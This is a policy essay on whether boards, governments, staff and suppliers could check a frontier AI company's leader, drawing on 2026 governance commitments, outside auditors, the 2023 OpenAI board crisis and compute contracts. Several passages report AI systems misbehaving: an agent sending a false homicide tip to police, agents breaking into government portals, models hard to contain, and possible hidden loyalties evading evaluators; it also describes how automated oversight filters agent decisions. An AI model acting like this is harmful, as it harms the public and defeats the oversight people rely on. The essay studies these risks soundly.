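By September 2026 the government had shown that it could act against AI companies, and it chose to let them supervise themselves. After a White House lunch on September 29, Trump and the heads of the main American developers signed a one-page *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Amodei, Musk and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among the signatories. Trump called the commitment "morally binding".

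Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the agreement's four layers of oversight. A company should monitor its models during training and use, partly to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it independently. An independent committee of the board should then receive all the reports and see that managers fix the problems.

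The reports go no further than the company's board. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives them or can punish a company that ignores them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also found no enforcement mechanism in the commitments, and quotes Trump's explanation that the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to get into them. However, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

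The commitment could still help directors. A board that gets reports straight from an outside auditor depends less on what the chief executive chooses to tell it, and a director who ignored such a report would be easier to sue for failing at oversight. But the commitment makes the government rely on the board for information, even though the board needs the government's help to exercise its authority. A chief executive who captured the committee would cut off information to both. At SpaceX, Musk controls the votes, so a committee would stay independent only as long as he allowed it.

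The government has not entirely given up its authority. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites. The White House responded that it was "not optional" for companies to report such incidents and repair any harm. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, contrast this with the voluntary system the president had endorsed a few weeks earlier. The administration seems willing to act after an embarrassing incident, which is different from looking for danger beforehand.

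Officials' willingness to restrain a company could also change if the public owned part of the industry. VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman has floated giving the government 5% of OpenAI, and that Musk has pledged one SpaceX share to every American child. A government with a large stake would have more right to ask questions. But it would also lose money by shutting the company down, and millions of families might object.

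### What outsiders get to see

Officials cannot act against an AI system they don't know about, and they learn about new systems mainly through testing before release. The James Madison Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, test models since 2024. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that Trump's executive order of June 2026 went further, telling a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access up to 30 days before release.

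Just Security argues that the administration could not have made this voluntary framework compulsory without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The framework is also secret. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models it covers. A rule that officials apply in private can be stricter or much looser than it looks, and a director has no text to consult when trying to work out whether the government knows about a system.

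Thirty days is a reasonable time to test a finished product for dangerous skills, but counting from its release is too late if the concern is a leader's private power. A model that helps its developer build the next one can change the balance of power inside the company for months before anyone plans to sell it.

Outside evaluators who work inside the companies see more. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. By 2026 it was reviewing Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists its sources, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That was good access to documents, but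 Anthropic's staff had written most of them.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, each working within an agreed scope. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

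These evaluators might notice an unreported training run, or see that a model obeys the chief executive too readily. But six people cannot follow the work of tens of thousands of AI agents, and a model's hidden loyalty might go undetected even by tests that an evaluator had months to prepare. The evaluators are also there at the company's invitation, and no federal law gives them a right to stay if the chief executive asks them to leave. Their departure would at least publicly signal that something was wrong, perhaps more clearly than anything in their reports.

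### Whether officials would learn in time

Incidents in 2026 suggest how long it can take a government to learn of a breach. According to Görgen, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026. The company did not notice these intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory.

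In the Australian case, about three months passed between the event and the warning. In that time, a company that doubled its resources every year would grow by about a fifth, and one that doubled them every quarter would be twice as large. OpenAI was slow to notice the event and slow to report it, even though nobody there was trying to hide its agents from the company. A chief executive with a secret plan would make both steps take longer.

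Officials then have to understand what they are told. At a July hearing, Justice Department lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, Huamani reports. The lawyers were defending a blacklisting, so they had a reason to stress how little the Pentagon could check. But if they were right, experts would argue over a warning that a company had built decisive technology, and the company's leaders would be well placed to prolong the argument.

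A company that seeks power by expanding its computing capacity would find this hard to hide, because it needs new substations and large shipments of chips, which are visible to utilities, customs officers and satellites. Employees also talk, and some have already told reporters about unreleased models. A government that tracked electricity and chips would therefore probably have years of warning of an industrial build-up. It might have almost no warning if a company's power came from a better model on machines it already owned, since those machines use about as much electricity whether the model is brilliant or mediocre.

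In that case the first outsiders to know would probably be the auditors and the directors on the board committee that receives their reports. The September commitment contains no provision for them to tell the government. A director considering it would have to weigh the duty to keep the company's secrets against the possibility that the chief executive would soon be too powerful to restrain. The company's charter, or a contract with the government, could settle that in advance by requiring the committee to report certain findings to a named official within days and forbidding the company to punish anyone for reporting them.

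## Evidence: whether leaders will still need employees and partners

OpenAI's directors used their legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but agreed to reinstate him within five days because almost all the company's employees threatened to leave. No government took part, and nobody asked a court to overrule the directors.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a charity controlled OpenAI's business, and the charity's directors answered to no shareholders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described Microsoft as a close partner that had invested billions of dollars, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI's employees had a vote on who ran the company.

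On Friday, November 17, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that Brockman did not attend the meeting. The board removed him as chairman but kept him as president, and he resigned the same day.

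Fan and Nguyen cite press reports that, by Saturday, pressure from investors and employees had made the board want Altman and Brockman back. No deal followed, and on Sunday the directors named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, interim chief executive. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described the heads of Microsoft and Salesforce trying to recruit OpenAI's remaining employees.

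The same day, employees sent the directors an open letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported that about 500 people signed at first and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 of 770 (97%) by the end of the day. The Sun Journal reported that the signers included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. Three directors had still not agreed to the employees' demands.

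Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the new board, joined by Bret Taylor as chair and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. The old board won some concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat at first, and an independent review followed. Stokel-Walker notes that the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety.

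### What the revolt does and doesn't support

The OpenAI case is strong evidence that the leaders of an AI company depend on its employees. The directors had complete formal authority, but they could not have run the company with only the 23 employees who hadn't signed. A chief executive who lost the same 747 people could not have run it either.

But the employees used this power against the board, to support the person it was trying to remove. Anyone who relies on staff to restrain a chief executive has to explain why staff would side with the board next time. OpenAI's directors had given employees little reason to side with them, because they did not explain in public during the crisis what Altman had been less than candid about. Employees also had money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put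 the sale in doubt.

The number of signatures probably overstates how many people would have left. Colleagues could see who had signed, and so could the chief executive, who looked more likely to return with each new name. Once 700 people had signed, refusing was the riskier choice. Nobody had to carry out the threat, so we don't know how many would have joined Microsoft.

Microsoft's role was at least as important as the employees' letter. It was OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing, and it had to decide how to treat a board that had just dismissed OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company remained committed to OpenAI. The Decoder (2023) reported that he wanted changes in OpenAI's governance but left the choice of chief executive to its board. He did not need to threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing, because his offer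 of jobs to all its employees made their threat to leave believable and removed most of the personal risk of signing the letter.

Automation might have changed the result in the board's favour. If OpenAI's models had been able to do most of the company's work in 2023, the directors could have let the 747 employees leave and kept the company running. AI that replaces staff weakens them whichever side they take, and it helps whoever controls the AI when they walk out. A board with that control would have less to fear from a popular chief executive, but if the chief executive had it, the board would lose the help of people who might otherwise refuse to work for a dismissed leader.

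### How much of the work still needs people

Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how far this replacement has gone. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. To measure this, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July records and sorted them into 378 detailed types. One copy of Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and another graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude was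 at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the measured work, but it did none of that work with full autonomy.

These figures suggest that Anthropic still needs most of its researchers. If supervising an AI-led task takes a tenth as many people as doing it without AI, a company that once needed 100 researchers would still need 77 when AI led 26% of the work, but only 19 when AI led 90%. The AI-led share of Anthropic's work has risen so fast since February that it could reach 90% soon, though nobody knows whether the remaining tasks will be as easy to hand over.

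Claude graded its own contribution, so an error in its judgement could affect every category. METR provided an outside check, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret some of the evidence.

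Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Investors who bought the shares were therefore paying partly for Anthropic to remove people from the work of improving AI.

Machines already do most of the oversight. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's live monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked roughly one in 47,000. Other systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review about 50 of them, which the software ranks as most urgent. A chief executive's order that looked like ordinary business might never reach a human reader, especially if they could influence what the software looks for.

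A research index may also be the wrong measure for a short dispute. A leader trying to outlast a board for six months needs the existing models to keep running and customers to keep paying. That takes far fewer people than building the next model, and Anthropic's 26% figure doesn't measure how many people it would take.

### Dissent without a walkout

Employees have more to object to in 2026 than they did in 2023. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reports that many staff no longer believe anyone can safely release their companies' strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said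 executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared their leaders would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Staff concern may have contributed to these decisions, but neither company said so.

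The sources spoke to a reporter anonymously, and Mills describes no mass threat to resign. The OpenAI letter had one clear demand, and staff could see the number of signatures grow by the hour. The dissenters in 2026 disagree about what they want, so an engineer who refused to work on the next model could not be sure that colleagues would do the same. Their views may also be more common than their anonymity suggests. Mills cites a public post by Anthropic's head of alignment that quoted an essay by Dario Amodei and said development is "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Because the post agreed with Amodei, the company's chief executive, it doesn't show whether staff can defy a chief executive.

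Some insiders favor keeping the most powerful models inside the companies. This might protect the public from misuse, but the Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Leaders would have capabilities that outsiders could not match, and the company's own staff would be nearly the only people able to notice if someone misused a model.

A lone researcher can already do a great deal with an advanced AI model. Mills reports that one Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The mathematician was still involved, but a leader with similar access would need very few willing experts to attempt something equally ambitious.

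### What protects an employee who speaks up

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act.

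Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass its reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. A safety researcher therefore has a legal way to warn the board about the chief executive without the chief executive finding out first, if the people running the channel are honest.

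The act doesn't protect most of the people a board would need in a dispute. An infrastructure engineer who notices that someone has copied a model probably does not count as a safety employee. The act defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and very large financial losses, so a chief executive's refusal to leave would not qualify by itself. It also doesn't protect disclosures to reporters, such as those the Axios sources made.

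Anthropic and SpaceX employees gained another protection when their companies went public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars public companies from retaliating against staff who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor or a federal agency. An engineer who learned that the chief executive had secretly taken control of a model could argue that the company was misleading investors about who governed it. OpenAI has not gone public, so its staff have a weaker claim to this protection.

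Whistleblower laws mostly offer compensation or reinstatement after a legal fight, while the company can threaten an employee's wealth immediately. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them. The laws are most useful early, while a leader still fears the courts and a report can reach directors or officials who can act on it.

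### Who can cut Anthropic off

AI that replaces engineers still needs data centres and chips, and Anthropic rents most of those it uses from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases.

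*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report published by KSL, details the largest contracts from a September draft of the prospectus. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the SpaceX terms from the October version. The table combines both sources with Kahn's account of Anthropic's customers.

| Partner | Size of the deal | Terms for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion to 2033 | Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computers |
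| Amazon | At least $110 billion to 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion to 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft commits a serious breach |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Neither side can cancel unless there is a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Business customers | About $13.1 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 | Many can leave with little or no notice |

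Huge commitments create financial dependence, but a contract that neither side can cancel also protects whoever runs Anthropic from a supplier's disapproval. Broadcom could not lawfully take back its equipment just because it disliked how Amodei treated the board. SpaceX could leave without giving a reason, but it can't give notice on the first of its two agreements until January 2027. That agreement will therefore run until at least April, whereas the OpenAI crisis was over in five days.

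A board that had lawfully dismissed its chief executive could ask a cloud provider to suspend the company's account without waiting for an exit clause, because the company is the customer. A provider that agreed would have a good defence against a claim for breach of contract. Cloud companies' standard terms also usually let them suspend an account quickly over a security threat or an unpaid bill, though a customer as large as Anthropic negotiates its own terms. The long notice periods matter most if the leader controls the board and a supplier wants to object on its own initiative.

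Customers could leave faster than any supplier, and their payments fund Anthropic's other contracts. Roughly 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use. But Mowshowitz counts $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand before its share sale. About $70 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. At that rate, its savings would cover them for nearly two years without any customers, leaving aside salaries and other costs. A boycott would hurt the share price at once, but it would work too slowly to settle a fight over who runs the company.

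Lenders also have some influence, mostly over a company's growth. In *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments either can be terminated or depends on conditions such as suppliers obtaining finance, buildings or permits. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that money after September 2027. If banks refused to finance the suppliers, Anthropic might not get its next generation of data centres, but its existing models would keep running.

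### Whether a supplier would use its power

SpaceX would give up a lot of money by cutting Anthropic off. A single customer provided about $5 billion, or 34.5%, of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, up from $1.25 billion under the original terms.

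Yet SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could do without these agreements. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX wanted to avoid filing the contracts publicly, so it had to show that its business did not substantially depend on them. It argued that other customers would readily take the capacity because frontier AI computing was scarce, and that it could also use the machines for its own models. Using them for its own models may be difficult. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg account that SpaceX had trouble connecting that data centre to its others because of delays and mismatched chips.

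Finding another tenant looks easier. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google already pays SpaceX $920 million a month and that Musk says it wants more. The chip shortage that would help SpaceX replace Anthropic would also make it hard for Anthropic to find enough free chips elsewhere. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The contract has more than doubled since then, but Anthropic could still afford to move.

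A supplier with this much power could use it for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's board. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns one of Anthropic's competitors. He might end the contract to weaken a rival, or keep it going for the rent, regardless of how Anthropic's leaders behaved. Anthropic gives investors a similar warning about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which it describes as investors, customers, suppliers and competitors at once. Suppliers are also becoming shareholders. The chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, so it would lose money on its investment if it helped shut the company down.

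Microsoft's behaviour in 2023 is the closest thing to a test, and it should worry a board. Microsoft protected its access to OpenAI's staff, and the surest way to do that was to help the chief executive the staff wanted to follow. A supplier in the same position today might side with whoever seemed most likely to keep the models running and keep paying. Directors could improve their chances by specifying in the contract, before any dispute arises, whose instructions the supplier must follow during one.

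### Companies that own their data centres

Anthropic is moving away from relying only on cloud companies and towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. A defiant chief executive would need the cooperation of one fewer outside partner at a site the company controls.

SpaceX has gone further and runs its own large data centres, but it still needs power and permission to generate it. 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* reported in July 2026 that plaintiffs had asked a court to shut down the gas turbines supplying Colossus 2, because SpaceX was allegedly running them without the necessary permits. The article predicted that a court would order a shutdown until SpaceX obtained them, perhaps after a grace period. Generating its own electricity made SpaceX less dependent on a utility, but it also made the company more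 vulnerable to court orders.

Owning data centres doesn't make a company self-sufficient. Google has some of the largest in the world and still rents from SpaceX. A leader trying to expand quickly will probably need other companies' machines for years, though one who only needs to keep an existing model running could manage with much less computing power.

### How to tell when people are no longer needed

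The most direct evidence would come from a company that lost many of its researchers. If half of them left and the next model still arrived on time with the expected abilities, the remaining staff would know that a walkout was no longer much of a threat. A long delay would suggest that it still was. A company could also test this by giving a randomly chosen half of its engineers a month off and having outside evaluators measure what slowed down. Directors would learn from the result how many refusals they would need to stop a leader.

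Companies offer researchers large sums because losing them would do serious harm. If pay fell sharply while revenue and computing budgets kept growing, leaders would probably have found a substitute. This evidence would not be conclusive, since a glut of qualified people would also lower pay. A high score on Anthropic's research index would not be conclusive either, unless the index also covered security, maintenance and the people who hold the passwords. For a boardroom dispute, the important figure is the smallest number of people who could keep the existing systems running for several months without anyone else's consent.

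A company that lost its largest computing provider and kept both its models and its research going would be evidence that leaders no longer need suppliers. Anthropic may face a similar loss in 2027 if either side ends the SpaceX agreements before the replacement capacity is ready. Leaders will probably depend on people longest for physical work. People still have to replace failed chips, repair cooling systems and connect new machines, and a leader would need them until robots could keep a large data centre running for months with nobody in the building.
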